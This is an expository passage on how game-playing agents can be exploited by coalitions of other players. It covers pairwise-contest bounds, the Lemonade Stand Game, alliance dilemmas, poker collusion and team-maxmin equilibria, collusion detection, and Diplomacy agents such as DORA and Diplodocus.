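One requirement is that the game should be close to a sum of zero-sum contests between pairs of players, like Offense-Defense. In such a game, what Ann takes from the agent does not depend on what Ben does, so the worst a coalition can do is the sum of the worst that each member can do alone. The coin game does not meet this requirement. When the agent shows heads, it gets $0 if both others show heads, −$2 if both show tails, and $1 in each of the two mixed cases. If its payoff were an amount set by Ann's coin plus an amount set by Ben's, the two matched cases would add up to the same total as the two mixed cases, but the matched cases add up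 to −$2 and the mixed cases to $2.

Offense-Defense passes the test, but the agent is still vulnerable, so MacQueen and Wright add a further requirement called subgame stability. The policies that form an equilibrium in the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in each pairwise contest taken alone. Let γ be the most that any player could gain by changing its policy in one contest, ignoring the others. Each contest is zero-sum, so an opponent's gain is the agent's loss, and an agent with $n-1$ opponents can lose at most $(n-1)\gamma$. In Offense-Defense, Ann's contest with the agent is far from equilibrium because she could gain β by attacking, and only her fear of Ben stops her. Thus γ equals β, and the agent loses exactly the bound of 2β when the fear is gone.

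Few real games split perfectly into pairwise contests. If δ is the largest gap between a player's real payoff and its payoff in a pairwise approximation of the game, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i \;\le\; (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

provided that the approximation is also subgame stable.

MacQueen and Wright tested this on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a game with eight cards, one private card for each player, one public card and two rounds of betting. They trained policies by self-play with CFR+, an algorithm that repeatedly shifts towards actions that would have earned more in earlier play. They ran 30 tests, each combining policies from 30 training runs with different random starting points. For each test, they fitted a sum of pairwise contests to the policies' payoffs.

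The fit was close, with an average δ of 0.009 and γ of 0.004, giving a bound of about 0.026 in the game's payoff units. MacQueen and Wright then seated policies from different runs together and measured the greatest loss. The bound was between 1.89 and 3.05 times this loss, so it held every time without being far too loose. A toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on shared conventions, had much higher δ and γ, and its self-play policies were highly vulnerable to unfamiliar partners. They conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold 'em resembles Leduc poker, at least in the part of the game that good players reach.

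That last condition limits how far the poker result applies to coalitions. The close fit applies only to the policies in the Leduc tests, which all came from training in which every player pursued its own winnings. Bad Card, another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, shows why this matters. One player holds a losing card and the other two hold winning ones. If the player with the losing card stays in, it wins only if both of the others fold. Its payoff therefore depends on the combination of their actions, so the game does not split into pairwise contests. It does split if nobody folds a winning card, and a selfish player never would. But a player might make that sacrifice to help a partner, just as Ben sold Tennessee Avenue below its price in the Monopoly example. Self-play that is safe among selfish players could therefore be unsafe when two of the others cooperate.

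### The Lemonade Stand Game

An island has twelve places for a lemonade stand, spaced around its shore like the hours on a clock. Three sellers choose their places at the same time each night, and customers go to the nearest stand the next day. A seller scores the number of places to its clockwise neighbour plus the number to its anticlockwise neighbour. If exactly two sellers share a place, they score 6 each and the third scores 12. If all three share a place, they score 8 each. The scores always add up to 24, so an equal share is 8. A game lasts 100 rounds.

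Ann sits at 12 o'clock and Ben at 6 o'clock. If the agent sits at 2 o'clock, it is two places from Ann and four from Ben, so it scores 6. The two distances add up to 6 anywhere else between them, and the agent also scores 6 if it shares a place with either of them, so no place gives it more than 6. Ann and Ben split the other 18 points, which gives them 9 each on average if the agent moves around at random.

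This coalition is an equilibrium, unlike the attack in Offense-Defense, because the agent has nothing better to switch to and neither Ann nor Ben can gain by moving. Ann and Ben also don't need a shared secret, since each can stay in one place all summer. The game is therefore an example of what Ge and colleagues proved, that an equal share may be impossible against opponents with fixed but different policies.

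Ann and Ben could also try to sandwich the agent. If it stays at 2 o'clock while they sit at 1 and 3, it scores 2 and they score 11 each. But the agent can escape by moving to the far side of the island, where it scores 10 and they score 14 between them.

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) reports on two contests between programs, held in December 2009 and November 2010 with nine teams in each. Computing an equilibrium is little help to an entrant because the game has so many, and a player following one may do very badly with players following another. Even with one seller's place fixed, there are 53 equilibria in which nobody randomises. In a preliminary trial, a program that never moved its stand beat a variety of sophisticated programs.

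Two programs sat opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the 2009 contest and 96.7% in 2010. Random choices would produce this in about 22.9% of rounds. Some player was sandwiched, scoring below 6, in 14.8% of rounds in 2009 and 1.6% in 2010, compared with 41.7% under random play. Zinkevich and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same if they ignored scores from every round without an opposite pair, so success depended on forming pairs and on how much a program earned within them.

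The programs came from different teams and could not send messages, so they signalled through where they sat. A program invites the others to sit opposite it by staying in one place, and another accepts by moving there. Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues call these policies Stick and Follow in *EA2*. Their program, also called EA2, won the 2009 contest by switching between the two. It stayed put for the first five rounds, then estimated how closely each opponent matched either policy, giving more weight to recent moves. It sat opposite an opponent that tended to stay still, and stayed where it was when an opponent tended to follow.

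| Program | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| EA2 | Sticks or follows, depending on the opponents | 8.62 |
| Pujara | Almost always sticks | 8.52 |
| RL3 | Sticks or follows, with extra rules | 8.51 |
| Waugh | Close to Follow | 8.20 |
| ACT-R | Alternates between sticking and following | 8.15 |
| Schapire | Close to Follow | 7.75 |
| Brown | Statistical and regret-based methods | 7.67 |
| FrozenPontiac | Close to Follow | 7.58 |
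| Kuhlmann | Random | 6.99 |

The random program came last because the others had no reason to choose it as a partner, although choosing at random is consistent with an equilibrium and guarantees an average of 6 against any opponents. Pujara played a nearly fixed policy and did very well, because the others could easily find a place opposite it. Being predictable can therefore attract allies in this game, whereas in an ordinary two-player contest it would mostly help the opponent.

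EA2 could also lose. In Sykulski and colleagues' more detailed tests, RL3 was quicker to sit opposite Pujara, and EA2 averaged 6.84, compared with 7.91 for RL3 and 9.23 for Pujara. An excluded player cannot raise its own score above 6, but its position determines how the other two split the remaining 18 points. EA2 used this to try to break up pairs. It would take the same position as the partner that seemed more willing to move, which cut that partner's score to 6, and then move to make a different arrangement more attractive. This seems to have kept RL3 from pairing up with ACT-R in another line-up, but it did not separate RL3 from Pujara.

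Members of the same group later built TeamUP, which learns from play how opponents react when it leads or follows. In *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012), Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues re-ran the first tournament with TeamUP included. TeamUP came first and the original winner came second. They call its behaviour tacit collusion, but "coalition" is the better word here because the organisers had no objection to partnerships. The draft rules for 2012, in *The Lemonade Stand Game* (2012), allow programs to work out how to collude but forbid teams to discuss the game with one another.

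### Why training may never show an agent a coalition

The teams in the lemonade contests knew that partners were valuable and wrote programs to look for them. An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover this itself. Hughes and colleagues argue that it often won't, because the first steps towards an alliance can lower its reward.

A social dilemma is a two-player game in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to. Let $R$ be each player's payoff when both cooperate and $P$ when neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets $S$ and the other gets $T$. The game is a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$, and either $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear). An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that two players face within a larger zero-sum game because of the other players' policies.

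Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions to see how often fixing one player's policy leaves the other two in a dilemma. They tried eleven probabilities for the fixed policy in each game. At least one of these policies produced a dilemma in 54% of the games, and dilemmas were more common when the fixed policy was close to deterministic. In 12% of those games, the dilemma was strict, meaning that mutual cooperation also beat taking turns at exploiting each other.

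Two simple games show how learners respond. In Matching, if one player's action differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. In Odd One Out, that player gets 1 and the others get nothing. In both games, everyone gets 1/3 if all three actions match. Suppose the player with the fixed policy, whom Hughes and colleagues call the stubborn player, always shows heads.

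| What the two learners show | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| One heads, one tails | Heads gets 1/2, tails gets 0 | Heads gets 0, tails gets 1 |
| Both tails | 1/2 each | 0 each |

Matching is the coin game in different units (subtract 1/3 from every payoff and multiply by $6). The learners do best when both show tails, which gives them 1/2 each and the stubborn player nothing. But a learner that shows tails while the other shows heads gets zero, so heads has the higher average payoff unless the other learner is certain to show tails. Gradient-based learning adjusts each policy in small steps towards higher payoffs, so it moves both learners to heads, where they get 1/3 each.

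In Odd One Out, the learners do even worse. Tails is at least as good as heads for each of them whatever the other does, so both drift towards tails. The stubborn player then becomes the odd one out every time and wins everything. The learners would do better if each sometimes showed heads. Let both do so independently with probability $p$. With probability $p^2$ all three coins match, and the learners get 2/3 between them. With probability $2p(1-p)$ exactly one learner shows tails and wins 1. Their joint payoff is

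$$\tfrac{2}{3}p^2 + 2p(1-p) \;=\; 2p - \tfrac{4}{3}p^2$$

The slope of this curve, $2 - \tfrac{8}{3}p$, is zero at $p = 3/4$. Their joint payoff there is $3/2 - 3/4 = 3/4$, or 3/8 each, compared with the zero that learning leads to. (They could get 1/2 each by taking turns to show tails, but they would need some way to agree whose turn it was.)

Suppose the stubborn player is the agent being trained. In Odd One Out, it gets a payoff of 1 in every round against learners that have converged. If it later meets two players who each use the 3/4 policy, its average payoff falls to 1/4, and against players who take turns it falls to zero. In Matching, its average payoff can fall from 1/3 to zero. Training alongside other learners would not have revealed this weakness, because the learners never formed the coalition, even though it was possible throughout.

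Partnerships are not always hard to learn. In the Lemonade Stand Game, moving opposite a stationary stand usually improves a player's score immediately. Two selfish players can therefore become partners without either making a sacrifice, whereas in Matching, whoever moves first loses everything for that round.

Hughes and colleagues also tested reinforcement-learning agents in a longer game, Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of their own-coloured chips to another player or discard it. When these chips run out, the player who has received the most chips wins a payoff of 1, split equally if players tie. If everyone discards all their chips, all three tie and get 1/3 each. Two players who exchange chips can get 1/2 each, but whoever gives first may get nothing back.

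Agents that learned independently soon stopped giving chips away. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give it chips, and the two shared the win. So the agents could learn to cooperate with an existing ally, but they did not form alliances on their own.

The researchers then added contracts. At every step, each player could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two players' offers agreed, the environment forced both to carry them out. Two agents that could sign contracts, playing against one that couldn't, learned to exchange chips and consistently shared the win. The third agent's reward fell from 1/3 to nothing. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated. They discarded less and signed more contracts as training went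 on.

In another version, agents could break a contract but received a penalty of 1 if they had not carried it out within six steps. This was harder to learn. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break most of their promises, so the easiest thing to learn is never to sign a contract. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues forced agents to propose randomly chosen contracts some of the time during training. The agents first signed agreements not to give each other chips, and later learned that agreements to exchange them were worth more. They still gave away fewer chips than agents with binding contracts, probably because their partners did not always keep their promises.

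## Collusion at the poker table

Poker players are not allowed to share information about their cards, but two friends at a table of three can agree on tactics beforehand and split their winnings afterwards. For versions of poker with very few cards, researchers have calculated how much such a pair can win from a third player who defends perfectly.

### Planning without talking

Game theorists call this situation an adversarial team game. Team members share all gains and losses, and whatever they win, their opponent loses. They can plan together before the game but cannot talk during it. In *Ex ante coordination in team games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues point out that bridge also works this way, with two defenders playing as a team against a third player, the declarer.

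Partners can still pass information through moves that everyone sees. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that Ann will bet if she holds a high card and pass if she holds a low one. Ben learns something from her bet, but so does the agent. To prevent this, they can prepare a second code with the opposite meaning, and toss a coin in private before each hand to choose between the two. The agent then sees a bet without knowing how to read it. (Betting on a low card loses money if someone calls, so the partners have to weigh the value of the signal against its price.)

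Farina and colleagues note that partners who share their winnings need no further incentive to stick to the plan, unlike Ann and Ben in the earlier coin game, who each kept their own money. The team model therefore suits two friends with a joint bankroll better than two strangers who each hope the other will make the sacrifices.

### What a shared coin is worth

Take a simpler coin game, in which Ann and Ben score 1 if they show the same side and the agent shows the other, and otherwise score nothing. Ann shows heads with probability $p$ and Ben, independently, with probability $q$. They score with probability $pq$ if the agent shows tails and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if it shows heads. An agent that knows their policies will pick the side with the smaller probability. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

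$$pq\,(1-p)(1-q) \;=\; p(1-p)\cdot q(1-q) \;\le\; \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 \;=\; \tfrac1{16}$$

If the product is at most 1/16, the smaller of the two is at most 1/4. Ann and Ben can therefore guarantee no more than 1/4, which they get by each tossing a fair coin.

If the partners instead toss a single coin that the agent cannot see, and both show the result, they always match each other and differ from the agent half the time. They therefore score 1/2 on average whatever the agent does. They cannot guarantee more, because an agent that tosses a fair coin will show the same side as Ann half the time. Each partner still shows heads in half of the rounds, but the pair scores twice as much as before.

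The advantage of a shared random draw grows with the size of the team. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) analyses a similar game with $n$ players, counting the opponent, and $m$ actions each. Teammates who act independently can guarantee $m^{1-n}$, while those with a shared random draw can guarantee $1/m$. With five teammates and two actions, these values are 1/32 and 1/2.

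Celli and Gatti also consider teams that can talk during play. Suppose a third friend stands behind the agent, sees which side it is about to show, and signals this to Ann and Ben, who then score in every round. The team's guarantee is 1/4 without coordination, 1/2 with a plan and a shared coin, and 1 with live communication. At a poker table, the partners can tell each other their cards without a third person's help. Online players can do this by phone, so a model that only allows planning may understate what real cheats could win.

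### The team-maxmin equilibrium

In 1997, Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium for teams that cannot coordinate. Ann and Ben choose separate policies, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the opponent then chooses the policy $\sigma_O$ that hurts them most. The team picks the pair of policies that leaves it best off after this reply:

$$v_{\text{No}} \;=\; \max_{\sigma_1,\,\sigma_2}\;\min_{\sigma_O}\; u_T(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_O)$$

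Here $u_T$ is the team's average total payoff. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that no Nash equilibrium of the game is better for the team than this one, though some can be much worse.

To add coordination, let a plan be a complete list of what a player will do in every situation that could arise, and let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be the sets of plans open to Ann and Ben. Before each game, a coordination device, which could be a shared coin or a random number generator, draws a pair of plans $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and gives each partner one of them. The opponent may know the probability $\mu(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ of every pair, but it does not see the draw. The team chooses these probabilities to get the best average payoff against the most damaging reply:

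$$v_{\text{Cor}} \;=\; \max_{\mu\,\in\,\Delta(\Pi_1\times\Pi_2)}\;\min_{\sigma_O}\; \sum_{\pi_1,\,\pi_2}\mu(\pi_1,\pi_2)\;u_T(\pi_1,\pi_2,\sigma_O)$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi_1\times\Pi_2)$ is the set of all probability distributions over pairs of plans. The solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device (TMECor). The team could always choose a $\mu$ in which the two plans are independent, so $v_{\text{Cor}} \ge v_{\text{No}}$.

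Since $\mu$ can put any probability on any pair, the partners act like one player choosing from a list of joint plans. The game is then a two-player zero-sum game again, so the minimax theorem applies. In the original coin game, once Ann and Ben share a coin, the agent loses $1 a round no matter which side commits first.

### How much a team wins at small poker games

Kuhn poker is about the simplest form of poker. The deck has one card of each rank, every player antes one chip and gets one card, and there is one round of betting. Leduc poker, which MacQueen and Wright used in their self-play tests, adds a public card and a second round of betting. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) computed exact team values for three-player versions of both games in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, using Leduc decks with three cards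 of each rank. The table gives the team's average winnings in chips per hand, which are also the agent's losses. The last column averages over the three seats.

| Game | Agent acts first | Agent acts second | Agent acts third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.038 | 0.027 | −0.042 | 0.008 |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 0.066 | 0.038 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| Leduc, 9 cards, one raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 | 0.305 |
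| Leduc, 12 cards, one raise | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Leduc, 6 cards, two raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

The agent's seat matters because the positions in a poker hand aren't symmetrical. In Kuhn poker with four or twelve cards, the agent makes a small profit in the third seat even against a perfectly coordinated team, probably because it sees what both opponents do before it acts. In Leduc poker, it loses in every seat.

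A single seat's value reflects both collusion and the ordinary advantage or disadvantage of acting from that seat. Averaging over the seats removes most of the positional effect, since three honest players with the same policy would all break even if they rotated seats. A perfect defender therefore loses about 3 chips per hundred hands to collusion in the largest Kuhn game, about 30 in the nine-card Leduc game, and none in three-card Kuhn.

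These figures assume that the agent knows it is facing a team and how often the team uses each pair of plans, and that it responds as well as possible. An agent trained against separate players has no reason to play this way. If the team uses its optimal $\mu$, such an agent loses at least as much as the table shows. A team that has studied the agent's fixed policy can choose plans that exploit that policy's mistakes.

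A team can collude with a simple scheme. Farina and colleagues limited the number of joint plans the team's coordination device could draw from. In each joint plan, one partner follows a fixed plan and the other may randomise independently.

| Agent acts third | One joint plan | Two | Three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 12 cards | −0.023 | −0.015 | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| Leduc, 9 cards, one raise | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.282 | 0.293 |
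| Leduc, 6 cards, two raises | 0.245 | 0.704 | 0.798 | 0.836 |

A team with only one joint plan has no use for a shared coin. In the six-card Leduc game, adding a second plan and a coin to choose between them nearly triples the team's winnings from 0.245. This somewhat overstates the coin's value, because two partners who both randomised independently might win more than 0.245 without one. Three joint plans, which two people could memorise, earn 95% of the maximum. Celli and Gatti had proved that a team never needs more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of actions, a much looser limit that would allow 97 plans in twelve-card Kuhn poker.

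Celli and Gatti tested randomly generated three-player games and found that coordination brought small gains on average. In games with 2,048 possible endings and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, a team that communicates during play can in theory earn more than 45 times as much as one that only plans beforehand, but the average ratio in their tests was below 2. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, however, Farina and colleagues found in their earlier work that coordinated teams did substantially better than teams whose members randomised separately.

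That earlier work also shows that approximate values can be unreliable. It used fictitious team-play, an algorithm in which the team and the opponent take turns finding a best response to each other's average past play. After 1,000 rounds in twelve-card Leduc poker, the agent in the third seat appeared to be winning 0.022 chips a hand, but the exact calculation showed it was losing 0.085.

### Why a team's best response is hard to find

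In a small game, it is fairly easy to find one player's best response to fixed co-players. The player works backwards from the end of the hand and picks the action with the highest average payoff for each card it could hold and each sequence of bets. A team cannot work through its decisions one at a time, because Ben's best reply to a bet from Ann depends on which cards she would bet with, and which cards she should bet with depends on how Ben will reply. Changing Ann's plan for one card may change Ben's best reply for every card he could hold.

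A guessing game shows how hard it can be for partners to find their best plan against a fixed opponent. The opponent's policy is to draw a statement, such as "x is true or y is false", at random from a list. Ann sees the statement and names one of its variables. Ben hears only that name and answers "true" or "false". The partners score if his answer makes the statement true. Ben's plan has to assign one truth value to each variable, so the team does best with the assignment that satisfies the most statements at once. Finding that assignment is a problem called MAX-SAT, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

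Celli and Gatti use MAX-SAT to prove that a team's best response is hard even to approximate, and approximation gets harder as games get longer. For games up to 15 moves deep, their bound implies that no fast algorithm can always find a plan worth more than about 51% of the best one, unless P = NP (unless a large class of apparently hard problems has fast solutions).

Computing a team's optimal policy becomes easy if the partners can talk during the game, because they then act as a single player who sees everything that either of them sees. If they can't talk, the team resembles a player who knows Ann's card when making her decisions but forgets it when making Ben's. Celli and Gatti prove that with live communication the optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows manageably with the size of the game. If the partners can only plan beforehand, the problem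 is hard even for a team of two.

A fixed-policy agent's exact vulnerability to a coalition may be infeasible to compute, even when everything about the game is known. An evaluator who searches for the best team response and finds only a weak one has therefore not shown that the agent is safe. The difficulty gives the agent only limited protection, because colluders can make money without finding the best response.

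Better algorithms have made it possible to solve larger games. With the agent in the third seat, Farina and colleagues' 2021 method solved twelve-card Kuhn poker in 17 seconds, while Celli and Gatti's had not finished after six hours. Twelve-card Leduc poker, with 16,908 endings, took an hour and a half. A version of liar's dice with about 262,000 endings was unsolved after six hours, and Texas hold 'em is far larger than all of these.

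Another approach replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator who knows only what is public. The coordinator gives each partner an instruction that covers every card they might hold, such as "bet with a king or queen, otherwise pass". With twelve possible cards and two actions, there are 4,096 such instructions for a single decision. *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead has the coordinator consider one possible card at a time, which leaves 24 branches in this example. It reports speed-ups of 168 to 694 times on small Kuhn and Leduc games, and solves a game with five players. Unless P = NP, Celli and Gatti's hardness result means that no such conversion can be both compact and easy to solve for every game.

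The coordinator is still central to more recent work. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines TMECor as a Nash equilibrium of the converted game and covers contests between two teams. It argues that a Nash equilibrium of the original game is the wrong standard because it ignores teammates' ability to coordinate.

These calculations can also help the agent. Solving for the team's best policy also gives the opponent's best policy, the one that loses least to a perfectly coordinated pair. Farina and colleagues mention this defensive use, as well as the risk that cheats will use their algorithm. An agent could follow the defensive policy at every table, but it would treat honest players as a team and might win less from them.

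### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Pluribus learned a basic policy by self-play, using a relative of the CFR+ algorithm from the Leduc tests, and then improved it during each hand by searching some way ahead. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) cites Pluribus as an example of a multiplayer method without theoretical guarantees. Brown and Sandholm did not claim any, as they aimed to build a program that consistently beat humans in practice.

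In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands with five professionals at a time and won about 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). The professionals played under aliases, which would have made it difficult to arrange a partnership. They also shared the prize money according to their individual results, so each had a reason to beat the other humans as well as the program.

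In a second experiment, a single professional played against five copies of Pluribus, which raised the concern that the copies might gang up on the human. Brown and Sandholm ruled out intentional collusion because the program did not know who its opponents were and did not adapt to them. The copies shared a policy, but they had no shared source of randomness and no way to recognise each other.

The win rate therefore shows how well Pluribus did against strong players who each played for themselves. The experiments do not show how much two professionals with a joint bankroll and a private code could have won from it. Self-play had not prepared it for such a pair, because every copy was trying to maximise its own winnings. Pluribus also did not adapt to its opponents, so it could not have changed its approach after a run of losses. It might still have done well, since the three-card Kuhn game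 shows that collusion is not always profitable.

### Catching colluders from the record

*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (2013), by Parisa Mazrooei, Christopher Archibald and Michael Bowling, presents a way to detect collusion by measuring how much each player's actions benefit every other player. The method doesn't assume any particular pattern of cheating. This matters because colluders can switch to other tricks if a poker site looks for known ones, such as two partners who keep raising to drive a third player out.

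The method compares each player's expected winnings just before and just after an action, and credits the difference to whoever acted. Suppose Ann, Ben and the agent are competing for a pot of $60, with no more betting to come. Ann has a 40% chance of winning it, and Ben and the agent have 30% each. Ben folds, which raises Ann's chance to 60% and the agent's to 40%.

| | Before Ben folds | After Ben folds | Effect of the fold |
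|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $24 | $36 | +$12 |
| Ben | $18 | $0 | −$18 |
| Agent | $18 | $24 | +$6 |

One bad fold doesn't prove collusion, but adding up these effects over thousands of hands produces what Mazrooei and colleagues call a collusion table, which shows how much each player has gained or lost from each other player's actions. Two colluders should stand out because each gains unusually much from the other's actions. The researchers demonstrated the method on poker games between computer players, where they knew who was colluding.

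Innocent players can stand out too. If Ben is simply a poor player who folds too often, Ann will gain from his mistakes and will look like his partner if they often play together. An investigator can check whether his mistakes benefit other opponents just as much. Luck is harder to rule out, because a pair who have shared only a few hundred hands may have large totals by chance. The estimates also depend on assumptions about how the rest of each hand would have gone, and errors in these assumptions could make some honest styles of play look like favours.

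Collusion is harder to identify reliably when a site has many pairs of players to test. Suppose a site has a million pairs who have met often enough to test, and 20 of them collude. A test that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one honest pair in 10,000 will flag about 100 honest pairs, so about five out of every six flagged pairs will be honest. The site would need further evidence, such as shared addresses or payments between accounts, before banning anyone.

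A poker site records every player's cards, including folded hands. The agent at the table usually doesn't see the hand Ben folded, so it cannot tell whether he was helping Ann or just had bad cards. It also has to act during the current hand, long before it has thousands of hands to examine.

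## Alliances in Diplomacy

Diplomacy's rules, unlike poker's, allow players to ally with anyone and break their promises. An agent can do badly because others unite against it, because it cannot find allies, or because it cannot tell when its allies are about to betray it.

### Why every power needs help

Each of the seven players commands one of the great powers of Europe in 1901, such as France or Turkey. The map has 75 locations, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, the players write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit may hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, support the hold or move of another unit from any power, or help carry an army across water.

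All units are equally strong, so one attacker cannot dislodge one defender. Suppose the agent plays Germany and has an army in Belgium. Ann, playing France, attacks it from Burgundy and fails. If Ben, playing England, orders his fleet in the North Sea to support her, the attack is two against one and the German army has to retreat. A power with three or four units and several neighbours can seldom outnumber one neighbour without leaving itself open to the others, so it needs another power's units. Ben's order has to name Ann's exact move. If he supports an attack from Picardy and she attacks from Burgundy, his support does nothing.

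Alliances also form against whoever is ahead. Experienced players often combine to keep the leader from reaching 18 centres, so many games end in a draw. Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each player's number of centres $C_i$ and dividing by the sum of the squares:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. The scores in a game add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

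### One agent among six

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. "No-press" means that players cannot send messages and can only signal through their moves. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal actions in a turn, so a neural network proposes a short list for each player. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium over these lists, using a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It also tries changing the orders of a few units around one location to find strong actions that the first network does not propose.

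The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, and averaged 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA's fixed policy won 90.5% of its games, and still won 85.8% when DORA searched for extra actions during play.

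In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another, then swapped the two agents' roles. DORA faced four opponents this way. The first was DipNet, introduced in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) and trained on more than 150,000 human games. The second, SearchBot, adds a one-turn search to a policy learned from human games. The third used DORA's learning method but started from human play and kept drawing its candidate moves from it. The fourth was another DORA, trained with a different random seed.

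| Other agent | One DORA among six of the others | One of the others among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

Self-play scores could not have shown any of this, because seven copies of the same agent average 14.3% however badly that agent would do with unfamiliar agents. Both DORA and SearchBot do worse than their opponents when one copy plays against six of the other. The six DORAs average 16.5% each against a lone SearchBot, while the six SearchBots average 14.8% each against a lone DORA. Running only the first of these tests would have wrongly suggested that DORA is far stronger.

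A difference in strength cannot explain the last row either, since both agents were trained by the same method and whichever one played alone lost. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate training runs settle on different equilibria. Copies of one agent share habits about which unit attacks and which supports, so their orders fit together but not with the lone agent's. Like the copies of Pluribus, they have not agreed to collude, but the lone agent still misses out on their cooperation. Its low score could come from being left out or from being attacked by several players at once, and telling which would require a record of who supported and attacked whom.

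### Staying close to human play

An agent that will meet people needs to share their habits, but a pure imitator also copies their mistakes. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked for a compromise. They trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate human games and then penalised departures from it during planning. For a player whose actions have estimated values $Q(a)$, the resulting policy is approximately

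$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the player sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.05 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the player chooses B about 15% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it chooses B 94% of the time.

The agent, Diplodocus, models its co-players as having a range of $\lambda$ values, from high for near-imitators to low for players who mostly calculate. It uses a very low $\lambda$ for its own moves, so it can predict human habits in others without being bound by them itself. Two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, trained by self-play under the same rule. Diplodocus-High trained with co-players who stayed closer to human play, and Diplodocus-Low with a wider mix.

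Another agent, BRBot, is an approximate best response to the imitation policy alone. It was therefore trained on fixed opponents, in this case imitations of people. Each agent played 50 games with six humans. In a separate test, each agent played 1,000 games with co-players from a pool of human-like programs.

| Agent | Among six humans | Among mixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
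| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

The margins are one standard error, so the human games don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, but the games among programs do. They attribute the difference partly to overfitting to the imitation policy, which makes blunders that stronger players avoid. Still, BRBot scored far above an equal share against people it had never played before. Training on fixed opponents can work well when those opponents resemble the players the agent later faces.

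Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. One noted that BRBot signalled friendship to every power at once, so its signals carried no information. DORA, as France, attacked Italy, its only ally. Diplodocus-High kept offering the same alliance after the other player had turned it down. One expert liked Diplodocus-Low best as a partner but thought its reasons for switching alliances were predictable enough to exploit. The experts disagreed, though, and one rated Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

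Another player, Zijlstra, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus, as Italy, once moved into one of his Austrian home centres early in a game. Players usually see this as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. So even an agent anchored to human play can sometimes benefit from breaking a human convention.

The organisers took steps to stop the six human players from ganging up on the program, Diplodocus. They kept all players anonymous, partly because people who knew which player was the program could easily have agreed to attack it first. They also paid players by the hour, regardless of results, to discourage cheating by collusion. The scores therefore show how Diplodocus performed amid ordinary, shifting alliances, but not how it would perform against players who had agreed to eliminate it.

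### Cicero

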